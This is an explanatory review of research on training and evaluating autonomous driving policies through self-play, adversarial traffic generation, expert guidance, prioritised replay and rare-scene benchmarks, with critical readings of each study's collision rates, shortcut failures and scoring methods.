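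In a long test among copies of itself, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times as far as humans drive per police-reported crash. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had set all the vehicles to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances in how they moved. The test shows that cautious copies of one policy can drive among each other for a very long time without incident, but it did not include drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone.

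Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested their policy in Waymax without training it on any Waymo scenes. It collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. Cornelisse and colleagues' rate was almost the same, at 0.44%, but it averages over all the vehicles, while the Waymax test measures a single car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision in their test. They attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as a vehicle swerving into the tested car, and 78 to scenes that began with the car already in collision. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

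Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 would be roughly one every 600 km at 30 km/h, far better than one every 17 km. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high, and the researchers were judging their own policy. Whether a collision is unavoidable can also depend on how much room the car left beforehand.

The other vehicles in this test followed the recorded paths of human drivers, but a version of the Intelligent Driver Model set their speeds in place of the recorded ones. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on pedestrians who did not react, and two on other road users who ran red lights. A safe driver can still need to anticipate people running red lights.

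### When the other driver is not a copy

Self-play rewards any convention that works between copies of the policy, whether or not people share it. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and adds a reward for human-like driving during training.

Sisask and colleagues found several such conventions when they tried to build a policy like GigaFlow's for the Estonian city of Tartu. They set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No vehicles collided, but in 59% of encounters the vehicle on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. Two copies of the policy can avoid colliding this way, but a human driver waiting at the stop line would not expect the car with priority to stop, and one on the main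 road would not expect the other car to pull out.

Their policies also did much worse than GigaFlow's in Waymax, with collision rates of 2.20% and 4.32%. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures, including cases in which the car left the road. In 20% of them, a vehicle appeared inside or directly in front of the tested car, so the simulator at least partly caused the failure. In another 14%, the policy hit a vehicle that had braked, and in 11% it moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit. They conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation.

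In their tests, the policy with less driving experience crashed less. It had trained on 57 years of driving, while the policy with the 4.32% collision rate had trained on 630. The two used different network designs, and the better design evidently made up for the lack of experience. Both trained on far less than GigaFlow's 9,500 years, so the results do not show that the same methods would fail at that scale.

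Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more directly. They trained policies by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also trained a small network to imitate human drivers and penalised the self-play policy when its action probabilities were very different from that network's. In one test, copies of the policy controlled every road user. In another, the policy drove one car in log replay, so the other road users did not react to it.

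The table gives the results on unseen scenes. The last row is SMART, an imitation model without self-play. At-fault collisions are those the tested car caused.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions in recorded traffic | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Left the road in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
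| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Without human data, the policy collided almost three times as often in recorded traffic as among copies of itself. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, which the paper's headline result omits. The combined rate of these two failures fell by less, from 2.7% to 2.1%.

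The policy trained without human data finished its drives in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policies trained with human data, which also kept longer following distances and gave way more often. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the faster driving to discounting. Training with human data partly corrected it without any change to the reward.

Collisions also became less severe. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. These percentages do not match the 213 and 62 collisions the paper lists, but they would fit 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51, so the 2.0% figure may depend on a single crash.

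Log replay is only a rough substitute for human drivers, and it may reward a policy for learning the habits of recorded traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed drivers, the at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than any in the table. But the same policies had a rate of 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

### Gains that stop short of the hardest scenes

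Thirty minutes of driving is about 200 nine-second scenes, recorded from Waymo cars with expert human drivers. A sample this small can teach a policy how closely people follow and when they give way, but it is unlikely to contain many emergencies. Using 60 times as much data did not reduce at-fault collisions further, which also suggests that the benefit came from learning ordinary driving habits.

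On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the policies trained with human data rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. They still did better than pure self-play and SMART, so their advantage held in harder traffic. But these rates represent only four to six collisions, some of which were nearly unavoidable because a replayed vehicle cut in abruptly. The test therefore can't precisely measure how well the policies handle dangerous human driving.

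A second study from June 2026, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, applied self-play to a policy that drives from camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher that received exact positions. A student network then drove every vehicle in a world of simple rendered boxes and learned to copy the path the teacher would have taken in each situation. Finally, they used real camera data to adapt the part of the student that interprets images, without training it on human driving paths.

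They tested the student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that sorts its scenes into four levels of difficulty. The table shows driving scores for DrivoR, an existing planner, when trained on human driving and when trained by self-play.

| Difficulty | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
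| Overall | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play had the higher overall score, but the gain came almost entirely from medium scenes. The best alternative, another version of DrivoR trained on human driving, scored only slightly lower overall, at 38.1. On extreme scenes, the self-play version scored 11 points lower than the original and completed 35% of the route on average, compared with 47%. Self-play also raised the overall score of a simpler version of the planner from 20.7 to 33.2 but lowered its score on extreme scenes from 25.8 to 24.6.

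## Training on recorded and generated hazards

In self-play, dangerous situations arise only as a by-product of how the vehicles drive. A more direct approach is to find situations that the current policy handles badly and train on those. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this with ADV-0, a method that changes the path of another vehicle in recorded Waymo scenes. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less in both hostile and ordinary traffic, but they still crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes.

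### A driver and an attacker take turns

ADV-0 sets up a game between two networks. One is the driving policy, with parameters θ. The other generates paths for another vehicle and has parameters ψ. Training adjusts θ to raise the driver's expected return J and adjusts ψ to lower it:

max over θ, min over ψ, of J(θ, ψ)

The driver earns reward for progress and a little for speed. It gains 10 points for arriving and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road, and any of these ends the drive.

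The path generator starts as a model of ordinary traffic. For each training scene, it generates 32 paths for the other vehicle. Simulating all of them would take too long, so the program compares each path with the driver's last five drives in that scene, checks where the vehicles would overlap and how far the driver would get, and estimates the return. It then picks a path at random, strongly favouring those with low estimates. The simulator runs the scene with that path, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the driver on the result.

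These estimates don't account for the driver's reaction to the new path, so the researchers checked them against 12,800 full simulations. When two paths clearly differed in effect, the estimates were right about which was worse 80% of the time.

At regular intervals, the program holds the driver fixed and trains the generator. It takes pairs of paths from the same scene and labels the one with the lower estimated return as preferred. No person judges the paths. The training loss for each pair is

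−log σ(τ [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

where w is the preferred path, l is the other one, G is the probability that the generator gives a path, G₀ is the probability under the original traffic model, σ is the logistic function and τ is a constant. Reducing the loss makes the harmful path more likely relative to the original model and the harmless one less likely. The technique, direct preference optimisation, comes from the training of language models.

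The original model stays in the formula to keep the attacks plausible. In theory, the best attacker gives each path a probability proportional to

G₀(path) × exp(−J/τ)

Suppose a vehicle stays in its lane 99% of the time, giving the driver a return of 50, and cuts in 1% of the time, giving the driver a return of 40. With τ set to 2, the probability of a cut-in rises from 1% to 60%. As with importance sampling, a path with zero probability in the original model stays at zero.

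After the generator's turn, the driver trains against the new attacks, and the cycle repeats. Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced an older method, CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), in 2023. CAT also trains a driver on altered recordings, but its generator never changes, and it chooses paths by their estimated probability of collision. ADV-0 chooses attacks by their effect on the driver's whole return, so it also finds ones that force the car off its route or leave it stuck at an intersection. In one test, 21% of its chosen attacks caused a failure other than a collision, compared with 8% when it searched only for collisions.

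### Results against familiar and unfamiliar attackers

The researchers trained drivers on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, using six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random seeds each. The table shows average crash rate, route completion and safety cost. The first column of results is for drivers trained only on unaltered recordings. SAGE and Heuristic are attackers that neither CAT nor ADV-0 used in training.

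| Test traffic | Trained on recordings | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 20.9% / 69.2% / 0.59 | 18.3% / 72.0% / 0.53 | 15.9% / 74.2% / 0.48 |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% / 62.2% / 0.70 | 33.2% / 66.0% / 0.66 | 28.9% / 69.5% / 0.60 |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% / 64.2% / 0.68 | 31.3% / 66.7% / 0.65 | 27.1% / 70.4% / 0.59 |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% / 62.5% / 0.66 | 30.7% / 66.0% / 0.63 | 26.3% / 69.9% / 0.57 |
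| Heuristic attacks | 31.0% / 63.8% / 0.67 | 26.1% / 67.6% / 0.61 | 21.7% / 71.0% / 0.55 |

ADV-0 improved all three measures in every kind of traffic. Compared with training on recordings alone, it reduced crashes by 23% against its own attacks, 22% against SAGE and 30% against Heuristic, so the drivers had learned more than how to avoid one particular attacker. But the attackers are similar. In tests of the attackers themselves, each one sent a single vehicle along a path fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the drivers would cope with a different kind of danger.

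These drivers also crash far more often than Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play vehicles (0.44%), which trained on far more scenes in a different simulator. In ordinary traffic, the ADV-0 drivers' safety cost was three times their crash rate. Since a crash ends the drive, most of that cost probably came from leaving the road.

Results were worse when the researchers chose paths almost at random, which gives the driver varied but mostly harmless traffic. This is some evidence against the explanation that, with only 400 recorded scenes, any added variety helps, whether or not it is dangerous. Always choosing the most harmful path also gave worse results, perhaps because early in training the driver fails whatever it does and learns little from it.

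Results with the Heuristic attacker suggest the same thing. It was by far the most aggressive, causing a crash in 70% of tests against a trained driver, compared with 41% for ADV-0. Yet drivers trained against it crashed in 20.1% of ordinary scenes, only slightly less often than drivers trained on unaltered recordings.

Preference learning contributes less than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, the crash rate was 32.0% for drivers trained on recordings, 25.8% for ADV-0 without preference learning and 24.0% for the full method. Choosing harmful paths from a fixed generator thus accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Over half of the gain from preference learning came from one algorithm, TD3, whose crash rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. With GRPO, the rate fell by only 0.2 points.

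In a separate test with TD3, the researchers trained the generator on preferences collected against the untrained driver, then left it unchanged. The driver's crash rate was 37.8%, higher than the 34.4% for TD3 drivers trained on recordings alone. Attacks aimed at the untrained driver's weaknesses may be of little use once training has corrected them.

### Dangerous scenes that really happened

Generated attacks are a convenient test, but the training needs to help in hazards that occur naturally. The researchers therefore searched 500 other Waymo recordings for scenes in which a vehicle came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, crossed another vehicle's path less than a second before or after that vehicle, braked very hard or moved in an unusual way. They then replaced the recorded driver with the trained policies and let the surrounding traffic react.

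Drivers trained with ADV-0 had a near miss in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for drivers trained on recordings alone. They spent 34% of the time in situations that required emergency braking to avoid a collision, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% for recordings alone.

The near-miss rate is hard to interpret because it leaves out scenes that ended in a collision. A policy could lower it by turning near misses into crashes, and the researchers do not report crash rates for these scenes. That explanation is less likely because the need for emergency braking was also lower. The results are encouraging, but each of the four categories seems to contain only 16 to 37 scenes.

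### When repeated exposure was not enough

Training a policy on more hazards helps only if the policy can discover a better response. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single hazard in CARLA. A pedestrian steps into the car's path from in front of a truck parked beside an urban road. The truck hides the pedestrian until there is very little time to react.

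The baseline was D3QN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that chose one of nine combinations of steering and speed every half second. It collided in its first encounters and still had similar collisions after long training on the same scene. Its reward rose, then levelled off and fluctuated.

Hu and colleagues' own method, SAGE-RL, brings in an expert when the situation looks dangerous. (It has no connection with the SAGE attacker in the previous table.) Several networks predict what will happen over the next few steps, and the program combines the predicted safety cost ĉ with the networks' uncertainty û into a risk estimate:

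F = βĉ + (1 − β)û

If the risk estimate F exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over for a short time. The threshold falls when the networks' recent predictions have been inaccurate, so the expert intervenes sooner in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, if the threshold is 0.3 on an unfamiliar road and 0.7 on a familiar one, an estimate of 0.5 triggers a takeover only on the unfamiliar road.

The policy then learns to imitate the expert. Each example gets a weight of exp(Q_expert − Q_policy), where Q is the estimated long-term value of an action, so the policy learns most from examples where the expert's action seems much better than its own. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average risk estimate.

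In the truck scene, the expert was a policy trained on human driving and human corrections. With its help, SAGE-RL's reward rose more steadily, and the car kept a longer time to collision late in training. The car drove cautiously at first and faster later. Hu and colleagues report graphs and sample drives but no collision rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The experiment shows that one algorithm, with one set of actions, failed to learn from repeated exposure. At 36 km/h, a car that decides every half second travels five metres between decisions, and by the time the pedestrian appears, it may be too late for any action to prevent a collision. The policy has to slow down before any danger is visible, but it rarely learns through random exploration that slowing early prevents a collision seconds later. An expert can demonstrate this behaviour. Much more experience might also teach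 it, as it eventually did for merging in GigaFlow.

### Expert help in Waymo scenes

Hu and colleagues also trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes in which other vehicles' paths had been altered to create close encounters, and tested them on 100 more. FNI-RL is an earlier method that learns to predict danger but has no expert. Each table cell shows success rate, collision rate and average speed.

| Method | Normal scenes | Adversarial scenes |
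|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% / 21.2% / 9.3 m/s | 46.8% / 43.8% / 8.4 m/s |
| TD3 | 73.4% / 20.6% / 9.4 m/s | 44.0% / 46.6% / 8.5 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% / 12.4% / 8.9 m/s | 63.8% / 29.0% / 8.1 m/s |
| SAGE-RL | 88.4% / 8.8% / 8.8 m/s | 79.6% / 13.2% / 7.9 m/s |

In adversarial scenes, SAGE-RL had 70% fewer collisions than SAC and reached its destination far more often. The policies drove without the expert in these tests, so the expert's help during training had improved what SAGE-RL learned.

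However, SAC and TD3 are weak baselines. According to the paper, the reward subtracts 1 point for a collision, which one metre of progress earns back, and 10 points for leaving the road. On its own, this reward does little to discourage collisions, and it penalises swerving off the road to avoid a vehicle ten times as much as hitting it. SAGE-RL also learned from a separate safety cost, which is the same for a collision and for leaving the road.

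FNI-RL is a fairer comparison because it also uses a safety signal. SAGE-RL's collision rate in adversarial scenes was less than half of FNI-RL's, and expert help is one plausible reason. But the expert was a policy already trained to convergence by standard reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues do not report how well it drove. Some of the improvement may come from the expert's additional training.

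Tests with a small indoor robot come closer to isolating the expert's contribution. SAGE-RL reached the goal in all 80 trials, while HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert corrections, reached it in 70 and SAC in 47. These results suggest that learning from an expert accounts for much of the gain, but they are weak evidence about road traffic because the robot moved at less than half a metre per second around a few obstacles.

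The need for an expert is also the method's main limitation. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues switched the car to a new route, and SAGE-RL recovered faster than the other methods, but its expert was a policy that had already trained on that route. Such help is useful for transferring a competent driver's skill, but it doesn't work for hazards that no available expert can handle.

### Replaying rare events

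Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train more often on dangerous moments that have already occurred. Off-policy methods such as SAC train on random samples of stored steps, so they rarely sample the few dangerous ones.

Li and Okhrin had this problem in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), which uses a constrained version of SAC to limit the risk a car imposes on everyone nearby. They calculate risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, which depends on the speeds and masses of those involved. The safety cost combines the average risk, how unequally it falls on different people, and the worst possible harm. This cost was close to zero at most steps and occasionally jumped.

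Their method, EthicAR, replays a step more often when the networks predicted it badly. For each stored step, the program computes an error δ_r in the predicted reward and an error δ_c in the predicted cost, then sets the priority to

p = w_r|δ_r| + w_c|δ_c|

The weights on the reward and cost errors add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight. If a sudden danger and a routine step both have a reward error of 1 but have cost errors of 4 and 0.1, their priorities are 3.4 and 0.85. With full prioritisation, the program replays the dangerous step four times as often. To partly correct for this, it gives frequently replayed steps less weight in each update.

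Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 Waymo scenes and tested on 75 others. The table shows the average risk to other road users under three cost limits. Ordinary SAC, without any ethical cost, had a risk of 0.398.

| Cost limit | Without prioritised replay | With prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.071 |

Tightening the limit reduced the risk only with prioritised replay, and then it did so at each step. Prioritised replay also lowered the car's own risk at every limit. The results were less consistent for cars trained to protect only themselves. At a limit of 0.75, prioritised replay increased both their own risk and the risk to others.

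Li and Okhrin's main results are risk scores from the same model that supplied the training cost. They don't measure how many crashes the method prevented or how often the car reached its destination. All versions earned similar rewards in training, though, so the lower risk probably did not come from cars standing still.

Prioritised replay also depends on prediction error rather than danger. Once the networks predict a hazard correctly, its priority falls, even if the policy still handles it badly. Like a CVaR objective, prioritised replay can't help with a hazard that never occurred in training.

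### Realistic attacks and avoidable crashes

Training on impossible situations could teach a policy the wrong lesson, so the attacks need to be realistic and avoidable. ADV-0 measures realism with a penalty for unnatural or physically implausible movement. The penalty was 9.8 for paths chosen randomly from the traffic model, 11.4 for ADV-0's attacks, and 12.0 for attacks chosen only for collisions. By this measure, ADV-0's attacks are somewhat less natural than the randomly chosen paths, but the penalty doesn't show how often real drivers behave that way.

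Many of the attacks are avoidable. In 91% of scenes, ADV-0 hit a car that followed its recorded path, but it hit a trained driver in only 41%. Some of the remaining crashes may be impossible to prevent, because the attacking vehicle follows a fixed path and won't brake even when a human driver would. Reviewing each collision, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did in Waymax, would show how much of the 28.9% crash rate a better driver could eliminate.

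### The effect on normal driving

The results so far show little sign that training on hazards makes a car brake constantly or stay out of junctions in case other cars cut in. In unaltered recordings, ADV-0 raised route completion by five points while reducing crashes. In normal scenes, SAGE-RL drove about 5% slower than SAC, but its arrival rate was 17 percentage points higher. The extra arrivals seem worth the lower speed, though the two methods differ in more than the hazards used in training.

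ADV-0 also retrained two planners that had learned from human driving, PlanTF and SMART. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 42.0% to 29.3% under ADV-0's attacks, but only from 22.0% to 19.9% in unaltered recordings, where its route completion rose by about a point. SMART showed a similar pattern. The planners' speeds also deviated further from a target of 10 m/s, which the paper interprets as greater caution. But PlanTF's planned progress over the next two seconds increased from 14.2 to 16.5, which is hard to reconcile with generally slower driving.

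Training against a badly chosen attacker can make normal driving worse. Policies trained with PPO against the Heuristic attacker completed 61% of the route in unaltered recordings, compared with 70% for PPO policies trained on the recordings alone. The policies trained against the attacker also had a higher safety cost, so caution alone does not explain their shorter drives.

None of these tests establishes how such a car would behave on a quiet street. ADV-0 uses nine-second recordings chosen for their complex interactions, so even its "ordinary" scenes are busier than most driving. A test for excessive caution would need to count unnecessary braking, missed gaps and rear-end collisions over long stretches of uneventful road.

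### Dangers the generator cannot produce

ADV-0's researchers prove a lower bound on how well the driver will perform in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − (√2 γV / (1 − γ)) × √D

J_real is the expected return in real traffic, J_adv is the expected return under attack, γ is the discount factor, V is the highest possible value of a state, and D measures how far the trained generator has moved from the original traffic model. The proof assumes that the original model can generate every real danger, so it doesn't cover events to which that model assigns zero probability.

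Even where the assumption holds, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. The researchers report a D of 0.27 after two million training steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula subtracts about 73 times V from the return under attack. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results.

ADV-0 can make a vehicle cut in, brake or turn across the driver's path because its traffic model contains such movements. It does not generate fog, a fallen tree or a failed sensor. A method that only redirects vehicles would also not produce the pedestrian behind the parked truck. Hu and colleagues had to think of that hazard themselves, build it in CARLA and provide an expert who could handle it.

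## Learned planners in altered and unfamiliar scenes

Adversarial training searches for hazards that a traffic model can produce. A policy can also fail because it learned a rule that works in every training scene but not elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose that whenever a training scene contains traffic cones, they block the car's lane. In those scenes, a policy that changes lanes whenever it detects cones drives as safely as one that checks whether its lane is free. Both have a safety cost of zero, so neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a limit on CVaR steers training toward the second policy.

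PlanT 2.0, which learned to drive in CARLA by imitating PDM-Lite, picked up a very similar rule. Gerstenecker and colleagues found it by editing scenes and watching how the plan changed.

### A scene as a list of objects

The input to PlanT 2.0 is a list of the vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs around the car, rather than images. Each entry gives the object's position, size, direction and speed. The list covers objects up to 100 metres ahead, and a coarse map shows the road layout. The network outputs a path for steering and a series of positions for the next two seconds, which set the car's speed.

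When a planner's input is a list of objects with their exact positions, a researcher can move or delete one object and leave everything else unchanged. This is much harder to do in a camera image or a lidar scan. A bad plan also can't be the result of the planner failing to detect an object on the list.

### What the planner did when the scene changed

A construction site in CARLA has a large warning sign with cones behind it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the site into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve, as if the site blocked its own lane. It also changed its path for a site beside the road. When they left the sign in the car's lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight on. They conclude that cones trigger a fixed manoeuvre regardless of their position, and attribute this to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles.

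The next test moved the car closer to a construction site. At a moderate distance, the planner's lane change was correct. At short range, the car needed to turn more sharply, but the planner produced nearly the same gentle curve, which led into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the planner could memorise the curve without learning how it depends on distance.

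The third test changed only the car's heading. The car was waiting behind an obstacle, and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, even though the traffic was still coming. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful manoeuvres. In training, a turned car was therefore a reliable sign of a clear road.

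In another scene, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the vehicle moved, probably because CARLA arranges the parked cars in a recognisable way. But when Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car less than six metres from the vehicle, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive at 36 km/h instead. CARLA times the vehicle's departure by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays the departure. The planner never saw such a late departure in training, and it drives into the vehicle.

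Raising the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian moved PlanT 2.0's planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. The planner does not receive the car's speed as input, and it apparently uses a high limit as a proxy for high speed and thus a long stopping distance. It might then make a slow car speed up to match the braking pattern it learned. Adding the car's speed to the input, which seems an obvious remedy, made the planner worse overall in early trials.

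Two other failures can be explained without a shortcut. The planner sometimes grazed an obstacle because PDM-Lite passes so close to obstacles that a small error causes contact. It also hit roadside fences when oncoming vehicles strayed into its lane, because fences are not on its list of objects.

Most of these tests show the planned path in a few edited scenes, without letting the car drive it. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain the planner on more varied obstacles or a less rigid expert, so their explanations remain largely untested. One explanation has some support, because training on samples with the car slightly shifted and turned weakened but did not remove the effect of the car's direction.

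### High scores in familiar scenes

Despite these faults, PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 83.8% of Bench2Drive's routes and outscored PDM-Lite on Longest6 v2. Bench2Drive uses the same kinds of scenarios and objects as the training data, so a shortcut usually leads to the right action there. Adding a few altered scenes to the benchmark would also change the average little. If one route in fifty had a construction site without cones and the planner failed every time, its success rate would fall by less than two percentage points.

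Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes for *Fail2Drive*, a closed-loop test of how learned planners handle altered scenes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard scenario and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows success rates averaged over three evaluations.

| System | Standard scenes | Altered scenes |
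|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDM-Lite, extended | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned systems in standard scenes and the largest drop in altered ones, where TF++ overtook it. The rule-based PDM-Lite shows that the altered scenes are solvable, but not that a driver could solve them unprepared, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover them.

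The cone shortcut also appeared when the car was driving. Removing the cones lowered PlanT 2.0's result from perfect to zero on a measure that combines driving score and success rate. The measure is zero whenever no route succeeds, so the car may still have completed part of a route. TF++ had also learned from PDM-Lite, but it failed completely when the warning sign was missing rather than the cones. Systems with different inputs can thus learn different shortcuts from the same expert.

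PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path. On roads completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, its combined result fell by 70%, even though it received the exact position of everything in its way. It collided with crossing traffic more often when an ordinary car ignored its right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. CARLA's standard version of that scene always uses an emergency vehicle.

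The four best learned systems did much better when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Their combined result fell by 7% in those scenes, by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, such as following people walking along the road. Each of the 17 scenario classes has only about six pairs of routes, so the results for a single class are less certain than these averages.

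### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Alterations in CARLA are limited to what researchers can imagine. Waymo instead searched recordings from its own cars for unusual scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 4,021 recorded scenes, each 20 seconds long, with video from eight cameras. That comes to about 22 hours, although the paper gives the total as 12. Examples on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph.

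Rules applied to automatic labels picked out candidate rare events, such as cut-ins, debris and cyclists losing control. Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, helped to search for unusual objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those results, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,100. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency of such events as less than 0.003%, but the mileage figures support 0.03%.

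These scenes are rare compared with ordinary driving but far more common than reported crashes. A competent driver gets through most of these scenes, and a system that fails in many of them would have trouble well before it met a once-in-a-million event.

### Ratings instead of a single recorded path

Open-loop tests usually score a planner by its distance from the recorded path, which can penalise good driving. If a scooter falls in front of the car, braking and swerving may both be safe, but a planner that brakes gets a poor score if the recorded driver swerved. Rule-based scores require the exact positions of everything on the road, which nobody can label for a flock of birds. They also penalise leaving the road, even when that avoids a crash.

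Waymo had people rate several paths for the same moment. A motion model generates up to 64 possible paths, and a program narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when faults combine.

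The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with the three rated paths. For a rated path with score s, the planner gets

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

where e is the distance from that path divided by the permitted distance, using whichever is larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios. At higher speeds, the plan may be 1 metre off to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and almost twice as far off after five. A plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 gets 6.3 points at three seconds. Xu and colleagues take the best result among the three paths, average the results at three and five seconds, and raise anything below 4 to 4.

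That minimum makes the average less sensitive to severe failures. A planner that earns 9 points in 95 scenes and plans a fatal collision in the other five averages 8.75. The challenge page describes a slightly different rule, in which the minimum applies only to plans outside the permitted distance. Under that rule, a plan that matches a path rated 2 could score lower than one that matches none of the rated paths.

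Human ratings seem to be better than distance from the recorded path at identifying good paths. In a supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026) reports a test in the Waymax simulator in which the car followed each rated path while other road users reacted to it. The ratings identified the path with the best simulated outcome 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance. This supports the raters' judgement of fixed paths, but the test did not cover a policy that keeps making new decisions.

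The benchmark is open-loop because Xu and colleagues considered realistic camera simulation too expensive. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the car would recover from a small error or would have slowed down earlier.

The choice of frame may also let a planner brake without recognising the hazard. Raters were told to select a frame in which the recorded car had already begun to react, and the planner receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the car has started to brake, the planner could just continue braking. Xu and colleagues mention this weakness in an older dataset, nuScenes, where extending the car's past motion gives strong results without camera images. They don't report how well extending past motion works on their own scenes.

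### Do models that reason in language drive better?

Many recent driving models start from a network trained on images and text, and write a decision or an explanation before they plan a path. Developers hope that general knowledge about the world will help in scenes that are rare in driving data. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open.

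The table combines hidden-test scores from *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The last column covers scenes that Waymo hand-picked as especially challenging.

| System | Writes text before planning | All scenes | Hand-selected scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 | 6.414 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.780 | 6.654 |
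| RAP | No | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 | 6.944 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.737 | 6.727 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 | 6.893 |
| DriveMA, smaller version | Yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| DriveMA, larger version | Yes | 8.079 | 7.169 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.135 | not given |

The model with the best published score reasons in language, but it scores only 0.09 points higher than RAP, which does not. Scores for the two kinds of model overlap widely, and the models also differ in training data, size and method.

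Zheng and colleagues' experiments with DriveMA separate some of these influences. The model first writes a short decision, such as slowing down or turning, and then a path that should carry it out. Adding the decision step raised the overall score from 7.741 to 7.804, but the score on the hand-selected scenes fell from 7.094 to 6.832. Reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes, with the rater feedback score as part of the reward, then raised the overall score to 8.005. Most of the total gain therefore came from training on the benchmark's own measure. This is a legitimate use of human ratings, but it makes the score weaker evidence of better driving in general.

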